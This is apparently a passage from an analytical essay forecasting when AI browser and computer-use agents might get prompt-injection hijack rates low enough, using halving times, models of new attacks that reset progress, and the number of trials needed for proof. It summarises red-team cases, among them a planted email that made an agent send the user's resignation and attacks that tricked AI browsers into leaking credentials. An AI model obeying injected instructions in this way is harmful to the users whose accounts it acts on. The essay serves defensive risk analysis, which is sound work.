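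The 10-month calculation combines two different measures. The pace of decline comes from the share of computer-use scenarios that attackers could break within 200 attempts, while the starting rate comes from single attempts in a mix of coding, tool-use and desktop tasks. These measures can fall at different rates. Between February and July, the success rate per attempt in computer use fell 33-fold, three times as much as the share of scenarios broken. Using that faster pace would give a date of February 2027 instead of May.

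The image calculation has the opposite problem. It applies the rate at which classifiers improved against attackers who know every weight to a test that reuses people's old attacks on new models. The fast rate is for written instructions, and the slow rate fits the evidence better for altered images and models with public weights.

Both calculations also assume that attackers' behavior doesn't change. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more of its user's work. If the number of attacked tasks grows tenfold each year, the permitted success rate falls tenfold each year. At the agent pace, this lengthens the wait from 10 months to 18. At the image pace, if the number of attacked tasks grows by more than 7.7% a year, the permitted rate falls faster than the actual success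 rate, and agents never reach it.

It seems safer to assume that the number of attacks will grow while people are still giving agents more to do. Publishing a malicious page costs almost nothing, and one success against an agent with access to a company's accounts could make up for many failures. Attackers might still lose interest, because an attack that fails 9,999 times in 10,000 earns little and, as Anthropic notes, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

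### How many trials the proof takes

A company also needs evidence that its agent meets the limit. If a test finds no successful attacks in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. To lower the bound to 0.0027%, testers need about 110,000 trials without a successful attack.

Published tests are much smaller. Anthropic based each of its late 2025 browser results on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, many in the same environments. The July 2026 browser test had 129 environments. If each environment counts as one independent trial, testers would need about 850 times as many environments.

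Automatic generation could supply enough test cases. The security company PromptArmor uses attacks seen in real use to generate the test cases for *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. However, a thousand variations on one attack are not independent trials, because an agent that resists the original will probably resist most of the variations too.

An agent becomes safe well before anyone can show that it is. An agent that only just meets the limit, with a true attack success rate of 0.0027%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 110,000 trials without a hijack. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be 28 times lower, at about 0.0001%. That takes nearly five more halvings, or about eight months at the agent pace and 45 years at the image pace.

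The company could instead count hijacks in live use. Its agents meet 100 attacks a day, so collecting 110,000 trials would take three years. The company would have to go that long without a hijack and be able to notice any that occurred. Developers replace their models much sooner than that. Anthropic upgraded Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 after about two months, which at 100 attacks a day would give about 6,000 trials. Even with no hijacks, those trials would show only that the success rate was below about 0.05%, which is 18 times the limit.

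A tester can avoid this problem only by relying on something other than counting. If the software around an agent prevents it from sending money to a new account, nobody needs to test that action 110,000 times, though someone still has to check the software.

### A model with resets

The largest omission from both dates is that new attacks can undo years of measured progress. There were several candidates within twelve months:

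- In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections.
- In June 2026, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into bypassing their safeguards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported.
- In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. The methods ranged from an attack on Claude for Chrome to planting false information in an agent's memory. Anthropic published its zero for browser attacks four days after the article.
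- In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker multiplied the success rate against four Claude models by between 6 and 65. For Opus 5, the factor was 34.

Only the September result gives the factor by which the measured rate rose. The others show that an attack worked but not how often, and some may have exploited weaknesses that older tests would also have found. PromptArmor, which works in AI risk management and has a commercial interest in high figures, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It says its benchmark is the only one known to have had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

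A simple model can show how much such resets matter. Suppose the success rate halves every h months, and a new attack arrives every T months on average and multiplies the rate by m. Each month brings 1/h halvings of progress, and each new attack undoes log₂ m of them. The average time to reach the limit is then:

months = halvings needed / (1/h − log₂ m / T)

With h = 1.6, m = 34 and T = 12, net progress is 0.625 − 5.09/12 = 0.20 halvings a month. The 6.2 halvings from 0.2% to the limit take 31 months instead of 10. The table shows the average date for other values, counting from July 2026:

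| Average time between resets | Each multiplies the rate by 10 | Each multiplies the rate by 34 |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 24 months | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 12 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 9 months | July 2028 | March 2035 |
| 6 months | October 2033 | no lasting progress |

When resets come more often than about once a year, small changes in the assumptions move the date a long way. For a 34-fold reset, developers' gains and attackers' gains cancel out if resets come every 8.1 months. If resets come more often than that, attackers gain ground faster than developers do, and the rate drifts up until it nears 100%, though the formula doesn't include that limit. Nobody knows the true interval to within a few months, so we can't tell from the agent record whether the rate will reach the target in 2028 or never.

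The times also vary widely around the averages. If 34-fold resets arrive at random, once a year on average, there is a 44% chance that none comes in the first ten months, in which case agents still reach the limit in May 2027. Otherwise, they take about four years on average.

The company's agents also may not stay at the limit once they reach it. If a 34-fold reset comes just as they reach 0.0027%, they would need eight months to return to that rate. The company would expect about six hijacks in that time, compared with fewer than one without the reset.

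The model may underestimate how quickly developers can recover from a new attack, because it assumes they recover no faster than they made progress before. OpenAI describes a quicker process. A language model trained by trial and error proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker receives the agent's full reasoning before trying again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which should help OpenAI find new attacks before criminals do. In one case, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

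Suppose repairs like this take one month and fully restore the earlier rate. With one reset a year, the time needed to reach the limit grows only from 10 months to about 11. But at a base rate of 0.0027%, a month at 34 times that rate would bring nearly three hijacks, putting the company over its limit for the year. To stay within the limit, the company would need a base rate of about 0.0007%, which would take three more months to reach at the agent pace.

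The halving time therefore matters less than how quickly developers repair new weaknesses and whether they find them before attackers do. The record is mixed. OpenAI's automated attacker found attacks that its human testers had missed, but LayerX tricked Atlas six months after the December update.

### Whether the problem can be solved at all

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which persist because the people behind them adapt. It also said that prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, and that an agent can encounter malicious instructions almost anywhere, including emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and forums. OpenAI sells such an agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, though promising less also protects it when something goes wrong.

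Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar view that month, with a more technical argument. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the user's input as part of it. A language model has no such separation because it receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Training it to prefer some instructions over others only makes mistakes less likely. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection.

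The history of SQL injection gives another way to estimate dates. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, its use peaked around 2010, and it is now rare on websites. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. On a similar timetable, prompt injection attacks would peak in the mid-2030s and become rare a decade or so later. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches but gives no dates. His argument also suggests this timetable is optimistic, because SQL injection had a complete fix and prompt injection may not.

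Others share the doubt. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (June 2026), Poireault reported on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. The reasoning is much like that of David C. Bartoldson and colleagues, who see the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 as a sign that making large general models robust may be impractical or impossible. Rando and colleagues fear another decade without meaningful progress.

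The July results for Opus 5 showed zero hijacks in 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, more than 800 times the limit in the example. The Decoder, however, read the results as a possible solution for browsers.

These views conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI and David C say that nobody will remove the weakness completely, which would still be true if only 0.0001% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI expects its work to reduce the risk considerably, and its stated goal is an agent that people can trust like a capable colleague who knows about security, though such a colleague can still be tricked. The architectural argument also applies only to the model, not to the system around it. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining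 risk.

### Separate forecasts for separate uses

The dates differ most between uses of agents, and a single date for all agents would hide that. The estimates below are judgements that combine the calculations above with the evidence on agent designs.

Some narrow uses can already meet the limit. An agent might, for example, read product pages and enter prices in a spreadsheet, without access to email, payments or other sites. If a company runs 1,000 such tasks a day and one in 10,000 is attacked, it needs an attack success rate below 2.7%. Several models were below that in the July tests. For larger deployments, the company can use designs such as COBRA to rule out the harmful actions in advance. The date then depends on when companies adopt these designs. More likely than not, some companies will offer them at scale by the end of 2028.

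Even narrow designs need checking. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained everything the attack required. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries meant to contain it. He also said attacks have worked against agents with only two of the three abilities that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining.

The dates for supervised uses depend on how many hijacks a person catches. If users stop 90% of them, the permitted success rate for attacks on the model rises from 0.0027% to 0.027%. Reaching that from 0.2% takes 2.9 halvings instead of 6.2. At the agent pace, the date moves from May 2027 to December 2026, or from February 2029 to October 2027 with yearly 34-fold resets. At the image pace, the date is still 2053.

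The 90% is hard to count on. OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. Most people would notice a resignation letter where they expected an out-of-office reply, but fewer would notice a changed digit in an account number. Hijacks are also rare. If each of the million daily tasks ends in one confirmation, and attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, about one confirmation in five million involves a hijack. People who have approved thousands of harmless requests are unlikely to read the next one closely. Supervision therefore works best if the agent rarely asks for confirmation, and only for actions whose danger is visible in the request. For such tasks, supervised agents have perhaps an even chance of meeting the limit by the end of 2028.

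Open-ended uses are the hardest to secure. Design and supervision do little to protect an agent that is logged in to its user's accounts, reads anything on the web and acts without approval, so its safety depends mainly on the model and its filters. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that the agent pace lasts and, if it does, an even chance that large resets come at least a year apart. The chance of both is one in four. In some of those cases, such agents would still not meet the limit until after 2030, so the chance that they meet it by the end of that year is perhaps one in five.

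The chance that someone can show it by then is lower, perhaps one in ten. With yearly 34-fold resets, the average date when an agent has a good chance of passing the test with 110,000 trials is February 2031. Agents built on models with public weights should take longer because they are more exposed to altered images.

Users can make an open-ended task narrower. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their email and do whatever is necessary. Following this advice hardly changes the number of tasks or attacks in the formula, but it slightly reduces the attack success rate and greatly reduces the damage from each hijack.
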